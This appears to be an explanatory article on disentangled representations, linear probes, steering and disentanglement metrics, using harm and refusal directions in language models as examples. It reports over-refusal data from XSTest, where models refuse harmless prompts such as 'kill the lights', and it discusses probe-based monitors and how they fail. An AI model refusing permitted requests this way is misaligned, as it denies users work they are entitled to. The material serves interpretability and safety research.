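# Disentangled Representations and the Meaning of Latent Dimensions in Safety-Relevant Models

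## Latent dimensions and what reading one involves

A neural network turns its input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers, called a representation, and computes its output from them. Researchers call a representation disentangled when separate factors, the variables that helped produce the data, occupy separate dimensions. In a network that processes photographs of faces, one number might track the angle of the head and another the lighting. In an entangled representation, both numbers would change whenever either factor did. The dimensions are called "latent", or hidden, because they appear in neither the photograph nor the network's output, and someone has to work out what each one represents.

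In AI safety, the factors are harder to identify than lighting. Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers find dimensions in these models whose values rise when a request is harmful, when a refusal is coming, or when a statement is false. It is fairly easy to show that a value rises with harm but much harder to show what it represents, because harmful requests also tend to share vocabulary, subjects and the replies they get.

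### Activations, directions and subspaces

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input or token. A language model has many layers, and each one takes the vector at a token, adds information from earlier tokens and the result of further computation, and passes the sum on. These vectors can have thousands of entries. The simplest detector that Wu and Wei (2026) fitted to a 7-billion-parameter model in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* has 3,584 weights, one for each entry of the activation. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its value is one of these entries.

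We can't picture 3,584 dimensions, but two are enough for most purposes. If a layer had only two neurons, we could plot each request as a point, with one neuron's value on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. A request that gives the values 2 and 1 would be two steps to the right of the origin and one step up. A direction is an arrow from the origin. To read an activation along it, we drop a perpendicular from the point to the arrow's line and measure how far along the line it lands. When the arrow has length one, this measurement is the dot product, which we calculate by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For example, the arrow (0.6, 0.8) has length one, so the reading for the point (2, 1) is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

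The horizontal axis is also a direction, the arrow (1, 0), and a reading along it returns the value of one neuron. So a neuron is one direction among infinitely many. A dimension is a direction that someone has chosen as a coordinate axis. A subspace is everything that one or more directions span. A single arrow spans a line, and in a layer with three neurons, two arrows that don't lie on the same line span a plane through the origin. A factor like topic, which takes more than one number to describe, may need a plane.

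Early work studied individual neurons, with some success. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes studies that found neurons matching recognisable visual concepts. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem with larger components of language models in their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Because of this problem, researchers turned to directions that involve many neurons.

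Any two directions on a page can serve as axes, provided they do not lie along one line. Every point has exact coordinates in any such pair, so nothing in the drawing favours one pair over another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* raises the same problem about the features that current tools extract, which are not the only way to divide up a model's activity. The word "feature" is also ambiguous. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things it can refer to: a neuron, a direction, an element of a learned dictionary, or a component of a circuit (a small part of the network that produces some behaviour).

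### One harmless request

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "how to kill the lights in my room?" in a test of whether harm and refusal lie along different directions. The question is harmless but shares the word "kill" with dangerous requests. If a dimension has a high value for this question, it may track the word itself, or a topic, if the network places the sentence near others about violence. It may also track harm, in which case the network has misclassified the sentence, or the model's readiness to refuse, which can be high for harmless requests too.

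False refusals of this sort are well documented. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, including one that asks where to buy a can of coke. It also contains 200 unsafe prompts made by small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Röttger and colleagues attribute the pattern to lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to particular words. These rates are for 2023 models and are out of date, but the results still show that a model can refuse harmless requests, so a dimension that tracks harm need not track refusal, or the reverse.

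The candidate labels lead to different predictions for other requests. The table gives the value expected under each label if the network classifies every request correctly. A jailbreak is text added to a request to get a model to comply when it would otherwise refuse.

| Request | Tracks the word "kill" | Tracks violence as a topic | Tracks harm | Tracks readiness to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
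| "How to kill the lights in my room?" | high | low | low | depends on the model |
| "How did Julius Caesar die?" | low | high | low | low |
| "How can I make some counterfeit money?" | low | low | high | high |
| The counterfeiting question inside a jailbreak that works | low | low | high | low |

Real networks make mistakes, so a high value on the lights question is not enough to settle the label. We also need the values for the other rows and for many more requests like them.

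### Finding a direction, and pushing on it

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two methods. Researchers can break the network's activity into parts and then try to say what each part does, or they can start from a concept and look for the part that matches it.

The autoencoder, a network that learns to copy its input by way of a code, belongs to the first approach. An encoder turns the input x into the code, a decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂, and training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂. Each unit of the code is a latent. The input can be an image or the activations of another network. For language models, researchers mostly use the sparse autoencoder, whose code is very large but has few units active at once. Training mainly rewards accurate copying, regardless of what the latents mean, so a person or another model has to label them afterwards. Cirillo,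 Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that a sparse autoencoder's code is not guaranteed to contain the concept one hopes to find.

To build a probe for a concept, a researcher labels examples as having or lacking it, runs them through the model, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. A linear probe consists of a direction w and a constant b. For an activation h, it computes w·h + b, maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, and compares that number with a threshold. Probing can only find concepts that someone has already thought of and defined well enough to label.

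The difference-in-means direction is about the simplest probe there is. Take the mean activation μ⁺ over the examples that have the concept, the mean μ⁻ over those that lack it, and subtract:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

In a plot of the activations, v is the arrow from the center of one cloud of points to the center of the other. To classify a new activation h, one projects it onto v and checks which side of the halfway point it falls on. If the activations are shifted so that the halfway point is at the origin, one only has to check whether v·h is positive. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses this form of the rule.

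The obvious alternative to the difference in means is logistic regression, which adjusts w step by step until its predictions fit the labels. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a case where logistic regression finds the wrong direction. In this case, another factor varies independently of truth, and its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to keep the other factor from interfering with the classification. The difference in means does not tilt, because the other factor contributes equally to both means and cancels in the subtraction. In the paper's experiments on Llama 2 models, the difference in means generalised as well as the alternatives, and its directions had more influence on the models' output.

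The cancellation depends on the examples, however, and can fail badly. In an invented case, the horizontal value measures violent vocabulary and the vertical value measures harm. Every harmful example uses violent words and sits at (4, 3), while every harmless one is small talk at (0, 0). The difference in means is (4, 3). Harmful examples have a reading of 25 along it and harmless ones have a reading of 0, so the threshold is 12.5. The lights question uses violent vocabulary but is harmless, which puts it at (4, 0). Its reading is 16, so it is misclassified as harmful. The counterfeiting question, at (0, 3), has a reading of 9 and is misclassified as harmless.

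If we now add as many harmless examples at (4, 0) and harmful ones at (0, 3) as there were of the original kinds, the harmful mean becomes (2, 3) and the harmless mean (2, 0). Their difference is (0, 3), and the threshold drops to 4.5. The lights question scores 0 and the counterfeiting question 9, so both are classified correctly. The network is the same in both calculations and had a clean direction for harm all along, but the first set of examples was not enough to find it.

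Public safety datasets often resemble the first set. Wu and Wei found that in many of them the label can be predicted from the words alone. They built new datasets from minimal pairs, two examples that share every word except those that decide the label. In one pair, the harmful example is a question about which printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and the harmless example is the same question about "stage money". They also tracked words that kept appearing under only one label, and used them under the other label in later pairs.

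Something similar happens with truth. In simple sentences that place a city in a country, Marks and Tegmark found that true statements tended to be the ones the model rated as probable text (a correlation of 0.85). With "not" added, the correlation became −0.63, because a false sentence such as "Paris is not in France" is more probable text than true negated sentences. A probe trained only on the plain sentences could therefore track probability, or the close association of two names, and still appear to detect truth until it was tested on negated sentences. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along the opposite one. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two shared a direction, so what a direction represents can also depend on the size of the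 model.

Steering is a different kind of operation. It changes activations along a direction while the model runs, to see what the model then does:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the size of the shift. Zhao and colleagues add a harmfulness direction in this way at every token of the user's instruction. On the page, every point moves the same distance in the same direction.

A probe shows only that information about the concept is present in the activations. As Sharkey and colleagues stress, the network may not use that information, and a probe searching thousands of dimensions can also fit chance patterns. Steering tests whether the direction affects behaviour. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes found a signal of hallucination, the fluent invention of facts, but steering did not correct it in any of the seven models tested.

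### What depends on the label

Companies rely on these readings to monitor deployed models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now used to detect cyberattack requests in the public versions of Gemini. Having a second language model check every exchange can double the bill. A probe costs less because it uses activations the first model has already computed. Probes are less reliable on new kinds of input, and those trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

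Edits to a model's latents also rely on their labels. Cirillo and colleagues describe how researchers suppress an unwanted concept in image generators by finding the latents tied to it and multiplying them by a negative number during generation. If a latent is mislabeled, the edit suppresses something else and may leave the unwanted concept in place.

A detector can score very well on tests even when its label is wrong. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) examines detectors that are supposed to judge whether a case breaks a written rule. In one example, the rule requires a company to delete personal data within ninety days, and the company has kept it for four hundred. The detector flags the case, but it also does so when the rule is deleted or replaced with an unrelated one. Sadhu and colleagues also built a difference-in-means detector, which scored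 0.952 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its accuracy stayed the same when they changed or removed the rule, so "breaks the rule" was the wrong name for that direction. "Looks like the sort of case that breaks rules" would be closer, although the two names predict the same verdicts until someone changes the rule.

For the lights question, it matters a good deal whether the word and the harm lie along different directions. This raises the questions of what must be true of the data and the network for factors to separate in this way, and whether a training objective can separate them if they do not separate on their own. A further question is when a dimension can be called a representation of harm. Even if it reliably rises with harm on every available test set, a word, a topic or an upcoming refusal could have produced the same scores.

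## What "disentangled" means and how it is measured

Whether a network represents the word "kill" and the concept of harm along separate dimensions depends on the definition of "separate". Researchers have proposed several, and the same network can meet one but not another.

The definitions share a setup in which K factors (z₁, z₂, …) produce an input x, and the network turns x into a code of L latents (c₁, c₂, …). Nobody has the full list of factors behind ordinary text, so most tests of these definitions use images whose factors the researchers set themselves, such as the colour of an object and the angle of the robot arm holding it.

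### Four definitions

One definition, based only on the code, requires the latents to be statistically independent, so that the value of one gives no information about the others. The joint distribution q(c) then equals the product of the separate distributions q(cᵢ). Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, describe independence as a starting point that many researchers accept. They measure departures from it with the total correlation, the KL divergence between q(c) and that product, which is zero when the latents are independent.

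This definition doesn't include the factors, so it is easy to satisfy by accident. Suppose two independent latents follow the same normal distribution. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the two new latents are also independent, even though each mixes the old ones. A code of pure random noise also satisfies the definition.

A stricter definition requires each dimension of the code to capture only one factor (modularity) and each factor to be captured by only one dimension (compactness or completeness). Researchers usually add explicitness, meaning that the factors can be recovered from the code. In *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) use small counterexamples to show why no single requirement is enough. A code that is the same for every input is perfectly modular, since no latent carries two factors, but it carries no information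 about the factors. A rotated code keeps all the information but mixes the factors. If every part of the code is a full copy of all the factors, each factor can be read from its own part, but the factors haven't been separated. Zhang and Sugiyama conclude that modularity and explicitness together should define disentanglement, and they prove that a code with both properties lets us recover each factor from its own part alone. A part may consist of several numbers, so their definition doesn't require one dimension per factor.

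Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, start from changes to the world instead of a list of factors. Their example is an object on a grid. It can move horizontally or vertically, re-entering at the opposite edge when it leaves the grid, and it can step around a circle of colours. Changes that can be chained and undone form a group, G. Here G splits into three subgroups, one for each kind of change. Let f(w) be the code for the state of the world w. The code is disentangled with respect to this split if it meets two conditions:

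- f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every change g and state w. Changing the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it first and applying a matching change to the code.
- The code space splits into subspaces, one for each subgroup, and each subgroup affects only its own subspace.

The linear version of the definition also requires the matching changes to be multiplications by matrices. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) writes this as a separate set of matrices for each subspace.

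The definition rules out some separations that look natural. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then 90 degrees about another gives a different result from the same turns in the opposite order. Rotations about the three axes are therefore not independent and have to share a subspace. Whether a code counts as disentangled also depends on how the factors are split. A code with one subspace for position and one for colour is disentangled if position counts as a single factor, but may be entangled if horizontal and vertical position count as two. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a natural split and leave open how to find it.

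The weakest of the four definitions keeps the subspaces and drops the group. Each factor has its own subspace, with any number of dimensions and any choice of axes, and the other factors do not affect it. This definition suits language models better because it is hard to say what operations on the harm in a request would correspond to moving an object and moving it back.

### The main scores

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the simplest score. We compute the correlation of every latent with every factor, ignore the signs, and pair each factor with a different latent so that the total is as high as possible. If π(j) is the latent paired with factor j, then

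MCC = (1/K) Σⱼ |corr(c_π(j), zⱼ)|

A score of 1 means every factor has a latent that matches it up to shifting and scaling. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a looser version that takes the best-matching latent for each concept, so one latent can count for two concepts.

Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed scores for disentanglement (D), completeness (C) and informativeness (I). *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) added explicitness (E) and a simple measure of size, K/L. To compute the scores, we train a probe to predict the factors from the code and work out Rᵢⱼ, the importance of latent i for predicting factor j. The importances for each factor add up to 1.

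For D, we divide the importances of latent i by their sum, which gives its shares Pᵢⱼ, and calculate

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ, with the logarithm to base K.

The sum is the entropy of the shares with its sign reversed, and entropy measures how evenly they are spread. Dᵢ is 1 if the latent matters for one factor only and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. D is the average over latents, weighted by their total importance, so idle latents do not count. Completeness applies the same idea to a factor instead of a latent:

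Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log Rᵢⱼ, with the logarithm to base L.

C is the plain average over factors. Informativeness is Iⱼ = 1 − (expected loss of the best probe for factor j).

Explicitness measures how complicated the probe has to be. We train probes of increasing capacity, from κ₁ to κ_T, and plot their loss against their capacity. Let A be the area between this curve and the lowest loss that the code allows. Then

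Eⱼ = 1 − A / [½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓᵇ − ℓ*)]

where ℓᵇ is the loss of a baseline that ignores the code and ℓ* is the best possible loss. E is 1 if the simplest probe already does as well as any other. It is 0 if the loss falls from ℓᵇ to ℓ* in a straight line as capacity grows.

These scores can disagree. Eastwood and colleagues used a reversible linear mixture to spread every factor evenly over all the latents. In theory, D and C are then 0 because no latent is specific to one factor, while I and E are 1 because a linear probe can recover every factor perfectly. If all four scores are 1 and the simplest probe is linear, the latents are the factors themselves, except possibly for their order and sign.

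D also depends on the choice of probe. On photographs of a robot arm, the raw pixels had a D of 0.22 with a neural-network probe and 0.84 with a random forest, a probe made of many decision trees. A β-VAE, an autoencoder trained to encourage independent latents, had a D of 0.46 with the neural network and 0.39 with the random forest. The raw pixels therefore looked much more disentangled than the β-VAE's code when the probe was a random forest.

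The mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues introduced, needs no probe. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) defines the mutual information between a latent and a factor as MI(c; z) = H(z) − H(z|c), the reduction in uncertainty about the factor once we know the latent. For each factor, we take the latent with the highest mutual information, c₍₁₎, and the runner-up, c₍₂₎:

MIG = (1/K) Σⱼ [MI(c₍₁₎; zⱼ) − MI(c₍₂₎; zⱼ)] / H(zⱼ)

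The score lies between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues subtract the second-highest value because a rotated code, or one with duplicate latents, would otherwise score well. For continuous latents, the estimate depends on practical choices. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), for instance, sorts each latent's values into 20 bins and uses 10,000 data points.

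### One concept in two latents

Suppose a code has four latents and we care about two factors, harm and violence as a topic. Violence has latent 3 to itself and latent 4 is idle. Harm is split equally over latents 1 and 2, so its importances are ½, ½, 0 and 0. The logarithm of ½ to base 4 is −½, and the zeros contribute nothing, so

C(harm) = 1 + ½(−½) + ½(−½) = 0.5

Latents 1 and 2 matter for harm and nothing else, so D is 1 for both.

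No latent here mixes two concepts, but harm is split across two latents. A monitor that reads only latent 1 may miss some harmful requests, and an edit that switches off latent 1 leaves latent 2 active. The score also does not show how the concept is divided. The two latents could be copies of each other, or one could rise for requests about weapons and the other for requests about fraud.

The table compares this code with three others. Its values hold if harm and violence are independent, each is present in half of the requests, and the probe divides importance evenly between copies. C is the average over both factors.

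| Code | D | C | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in latent 1, violence in latent 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm copied into latents 1 and 2, violence in latent 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Both in latent 1, with a different value for each combination | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both spread evenly over all four latents | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third code gets a perfect MIG even though one latent carries everything, because no other latent carries information about either factor. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that this happens in practice with simple data and excludes such cases from its experiments. A MIG near 0 is also ambiguous. Several latents may share each factor, or the latents may have stopped carrying information, as *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) shows.

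Completeness also depends on the number of latents in the code. In a code of 16,384 latents, a concept split equally over two of them has a completeness of about 0.93, because the base-16,384 logarithm of 2 is 1/14 and completeness is 1 minus that. Anyone editing the concept still has to change both latents, as they would in a smaller code. Mueller and colleagues found low completeness alongside high disentanglement in sparse autoencoders, so the concepts in those autoencoders must be spread over many more than two latents.

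### Hard cases

Violent vocabulary and harm often occur together, so a code with one accurate latent for each will have correlated latents and fail the independence definition. The other definitions work better here because they concern what happens when one factor changes and the other stays fixed. They require such cases to exist, however, and Zhang and Sugiyama assume that every combination of factors is possible.

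The scores are less robust. For example, a code for two factors a and b of equal variance might have the latents 2a + b and a + 2b. Its MCC is 0.89 if the factors are uncorrelated and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, although the code mixes them in the same way. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) prove in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that the MCC of a linearly mixed code approaches 1 as the factors become more correlated. They tested the scores on codes built from formulas instead of trained ones, so that any misleading result would come from the score and not from the network. Mixed codes reached an MCC of 0.97 in these tests. D had the opposite fault and fell to almost 0 for any appreciable mixing, which makes a code that preserves every factor look like one that has lost them.

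Joshi and colleagues also scored codes made of random noise. With half as many latents as data points, these random codes had an MCC of 0.83, because among so many latents some will match a factor by chance. They consider the MCC unreliable once the number of latents exceeds about a tenth of the number of data points. A language model with 4,096 dimensions would therefore need at least 40,000 labelled examples. They recommend reporting a random code's score next to the real code's score.

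The day of the week is cyclic, so a single axis represents it poorly. On an axis from Sunday to Saturday, those two neighbouring days are the farthest apart. In the linear version of their definition, Higgins and colleagues put a cyclic factor on a circle. Day d sits at the angle 2πd/7, with Sunday at zero, and moving on by one day is always a turn of about 51 degrees. Identifying the day reliably takes both the horizontal and vertical coordinates, because Monday and Saturday have the same horizontal coordinate, and Monday and Tuesday have similar vertical ones.

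This code satisfies the symmetry-based and subspace definitions but doesn't meet the requirement of one dimension per factor. If it has four latents and the probe relies equally on the two coordinates, completeness is 0.5. The split harm concept got the same score because of a fault, whereas two coordinates are a sensible way to store a week. Joshi and colleagues tested codes of this kind and found an MCC of about 0.85 with two latents per factor and 0.65 with ten, although every factor could be recovered in full and D stayed close to 1. Mueller and colleagues avoid part of the problem by splitting each concept with several values into yes-or-no concepts before they compute the MCC. For the week, that would mean one concept for each day.

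Other factors can be read only from two dimensions together. Whether a request to "kill" something is harmful, for example, depends on whether the object is a person or a Python process. Suppose a code has one yes-or-no latent for violent verbs and another for human objects. The two are independent, each is active in half of the requests, and a request is harmful if both are active. Each latent then has a correlation of 0.58 with harm, and both have the same mutual information with it. Harm therefore scores 0.58 on the looser version of the MCC and has a gap of 0, although the two latents together determine it exactly. A linear probe can detect harm by adding the two latents and checking whether the sum exceeds 1.5. The probe's direction runs diagonally between the axes, so steering along it would raise both latents.

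This code is perfectly disentangled if the factors are the verb and the object. If we add harm, there are three factors in two dimensions, and harm has no subspace of its own. Joshi and colleagues describe the same situation in an electrical circuit, where voltage is current times resistance. A code that leaves out voltage loses no information, but the probe-based scores still fell. The MCC stayed at 1 whatever they left out, even when the code kept only one factor. In another of their examples, a factor is the distance of a point from the origin, √(a₁² + a₂²). If the points lie all around the origin, any linear probe would fail because no direction tracks the distance.

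### Containment and disentanglement

Most of these scores need the full list of factors and work best with one latent for each. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, point out that neither assumption holds for the concepts people study in trained language and speech models. They build on the subspace definition instead and ask two questions about the subspace for a given concept. Containment means that the concept can be read inside the subspace and not outside it. Disentanglement means that the subspace is separate from another concept. Linear probes supply four measurements:

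- retention, the accuracy for the concept inside the subspace (high is good)
- leakage, the accuracy for the concept in what remains after the subspace is removed (low is good)
- purity, the error rate for the other concept inside the subspace (high is good)
- interference, the error rate for the other concept in what remains (low is good)

They applied these to BERT, an older language model, using short biographies labelled with two genders and 28 professions. They estimated each subspace by several methods, including logistic regression and LEACE, which is designed to remove a concept so that no linear probe can recover it. The reference value in each column is the ideal result, which comes either from a probe on the whole activation or from always guessing the most common class. All figures are percentages.

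| Subspace | Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender | Reference | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession | Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession | LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession | Reference | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

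Logistic regression and LEACE each found a subspace from which gender can be read almost perfectly, but the subspaces are different. After Naowarat and colleagues removed the logistic regression subspace, a new probe still identified gender 98.7% of the time. Removing the LEACE subspace lowered accuracy to 58.6%, close to guessing. Removing the subspace found by another method, based on the covariance between activations and labels, also lowered accuracy to 58.6%. With two classes, that covariance points along the difference in means, so this result applies directly to the difference-in-means probe, the simplest probe in safety work.

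BERT evidently stores gender redundantly, and more than one direction may read a concept well. A claim about the angle between two concepts may therefore hold for the directions found by one method but not for those found by another. Naowarat and colleagues argue that researchers should check leakage as well as retention before drawing conclusions about how a model represents a concept.

The gender subspace looks almost perfectly disentangled from profession, but the profession subspace is much less disentangled from gender. Inside the gender subspace, a probe predicts profession no better than guessing, and removing the subspace barely affects how well profession can be predicted. Inside the LEACE version of the profession subspace, a probe gets gender wrong only 26.6% of the time, compared with 46.5% for guessing. Removing that subspace raises the error for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%.

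Naowarat and colleagues attribute the asymmetry largely to the difference in size between the subspaces. The gender subspace is a single line, so it can hold little information about 28 professions and is unlikely to overlap with other concepts, while the profession subspace has many more dimensions. The biographies may also contribute. If some professions in them consist mostly of men or mostly of women, any subspace that identifies profession will reveal something about gender, however the network represents the two concepts. In either case, a test in one direction is not enough to show that two concepts are separate.

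Enlarging a subspace to capture more of one factor can make it capture other factors too. In HuBERT, a speech model, researchers looked for a subspace that holds the speaker's identity. When they estimated it with LEACE from 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others, probes outside the subspace still identified the speaker 54.4% of the time, against 2.7% for guessing. LEACE guarantees that nothing is left behind only for the data used to fit it. The researchers then used 1,172 speakers and enlarged the subspace. As it grew from 40 to 700 of the model's 768 dimensions, leakage fell from 39.7% to 3.7%. But the error rate for speech sounds inside the subspace also fell, from 89.0% to 13.9%, so the subspace had come to contain most of what was being said.

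## When the underlying factors can be recovered from data

Disentanglement scores compare a code with known factors. For ordinary text, a method would have to find the factors in the data, which may not contain enough information. Factors are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them uniquely, up to reordering and rescaling. A method has therefore still found the factors if it swaps two of them or doubles one, but not if it mixes them.

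Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled inputs alone cannot determine the underlying factors. For any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many other sets with exactly the same distribution, in which every new factor depends on every old one. The result goes back to Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 work on nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), the problem of recovering independent signals from an unknown nonlinear mixture. In general, these signals cannot be recovered.

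### Two descriptions of the same photographs

Suppose photographs of faces vary in only two ways, the angle of the head (z₁) and the lighting (z₂). The two factors are independent, and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

u₁ and u₂ both have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (Var z₂ − Var z₁)/2 = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. Rotation leaves the joint density, exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)/(2π), unchanged because it depends only on a point's distance from the origin.

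Let g be the function that turns an angle and a lighting value into a photograph, and let g′ rotate (u₁, u₂) back and then apply g. The face at z = (1, 0) has u = (0.71, −0.71), and both descriptions produce the same photograph of it. Any given photograph is also equally probable under both descriptions, so more photographs would not help us choose between them. Turning the head changes only one factor in the first description but changes both in the second.

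The theorem doesn't require Gaussian factors, although their rotational symmetry makes them a convenient case. Suppose two independent factors are uniform between 0 and 1. Rotating them directly would turn the square they fill into a diamond, where the range of one coordinate depends on the other, so the rotation would be detectable. We can avoid this by transforming each factor into a Gaussian, rotating the pair, and transforming the results back. The point (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0) on the Gaussian scale, (0.71, −0.71) after the rotation, and (0.76, 0.24) back on the uniform scale. The new factors are also uniform and independent, but each depends on both old factors.

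The stretching is nonlinear, so this trick needs a nonlinear function from factors to photographs. If the inputs are a linear mixture of independent factors, and at most one factor is Gaussian, linear ICA can recover the factors.

The whole argument runs as follows:

- There are at least two factors, and they are independent.
- The function from factors to inputs may be any function, however nonlinear.
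- The learner sees only inputs, one at a time, with no labels, partners or order.
- Then another set of factors, completely mixed relative to the true ones, produces the same distribution of inputs.
- A learner that has only this distribution to go on returns the same code whichever set is the true one.
- The code is therefore entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets.

Dropping the assumption that the factors are independent probably doesn't help, since Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors. The remaining options are to restrict the function from factors to inputs or to give the learner something besides isolated inputs. Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning needs inductive biases both in the model, to select one solution, and in the data, to make that solution match the real factors. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found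 that none of the methods they tried was reliable without labels.

### Information that rules out the rotation

The table lists the main ways around the theorem.

| What the learner has | Premise it drops | What still defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| An auxiliary variable, observed with each input | Only inputs are visible | All factors respond to the variable in the same way |
| The order of the inputs in time | Inputs come one at a time | All factors have the same correlation over time |
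| Pairs of inputs that differ in few factors | Inputs come one at a time | Two factors always change together |
| Factors that are mostly zero, mixed linearly | Any function is possible | Too many factors are active at once |

In 2020, Khemakhem and colleagues used auxiliary variables to make the factors of an autoencoder identifiable. For photographs, the auxiliary variable could be the studio each came from. The factors have to be independent within each studio, and their distributions have to differ between studios. Suppose both factors have variance 1 in the first studio, but head angle has variance 4 in the second. Then u₁ and u₂ have covariance (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 in the second studio, so only the true factors, z₁ and z₂, are independent in both.

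Time order gives a similar test. Suppose the photographs are video frames, and the correlation between consecutive frames is 0.9 for head angle and 0.1 for lighting. The covariance between u₁ in one frame and u₂ in the next is then (0.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.4, while the corresponding covariance for z₁ and z₂ is zero. Zhou and Klindt (2026) point out in *Complete or Sparse*, when reviewing earlier work, that methods based on such correlations can recover individual factors up to their order.

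With pairs of observations, we can count how many coordinates change. If the head turns and the lighting stays the same, z might go from (1, 0) to (2, 0), changing one coordinate, while the rotated code u goes from (0.71, −0.71) to (1.41, −1.41), changing both. A learner that prefers codes in which few coordinates change would therefore choose z, without being told which factor changed.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, applied this idea to language models. One of their pairs consists of "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Five concepts describe each phrase, but only three differ between them. Joshi and colleagues assume that activations are linear in the concepts, so the difference between two activations is

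δᶻ = A δᶜ

where δᶜ lists the changes in the concepts and A is an unknown matrix. Concepts that stay the same cancel out. The number of concepts in language may far exceed the number of dimensions, but the activation only needs as many dimensions as there are concepts that vary within pairs.

The autoencoder learns to rebuild δᶻ from a code, with a cap on the average number of non-zero latents. Without the cap, the code matches δᶜ only up to an arbitrary invertible matrix, which leaves the rotation problem unsolved. Under further conditions on the pairs, any mixing of the concepts would push the average above the cap, so the code matches δᶜ up to reordering and rescaling.

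One of these conditions is that, for each concept, the pairs that keep it fixed must between them change all the other concepts. Suppose the concepts are harm, violent vocabulary and the language of the request. The condition holds if each pair changes two of them and all three combinations occur. It fails if harm and vocabulary always change together, because no pair then separates them. Minimal pairs that change the harm but keep the vocabulary, like those Wu and Wei wrote for their probes, provide the missing evidence.

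Joshi and colleagues also require the sizes of the changes to vary continuously, which is hard to satisfy for yes-or-no concepts. In a hypothetical example, harm and vocabulary both change in 70% of pairs and only one changes in the rest, always by +1 or −1. The true code then averages 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 non-zero values per pair. A mixed code could replace the two latents with half their sum and half their difference. When both concepts change, exactly one of these is zero, and when only one changes, neither is, so the average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3. The method would therefore select the mixed code because it is sparser. Joshi and colleagues note that a weaker condition than continuity can be enough, but some such condition is necessary. The theorem also sets the cap to the true average number of changed concepts, which practitioners have to guess.

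### What a classifier has to learn

The labels used to train a classifier are extra information too. Zhou and Klindt study what they force the network to represent. In their setup, n factors z produce the input x = g(z), where g is continuous and invertible, and the factors determine the probability of each label y:

p(y|z) = softmax(W*z)

W* has one row of weights for each label, so W*z gives each label a score. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. Zhou and Klindt call this "log-linear" because the logarithm of the ratio of two labels' probabilities is linear in the factors. The network computes m activations, h(z), and predicts softmax(Uh(z)), where U is its own weight matrix. The rank of W*, written n′, is the number of independent directions in factor space that affect the labels.

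If m ≥ n′, every encoder that reaches the lowest possible loss has the form

h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W*

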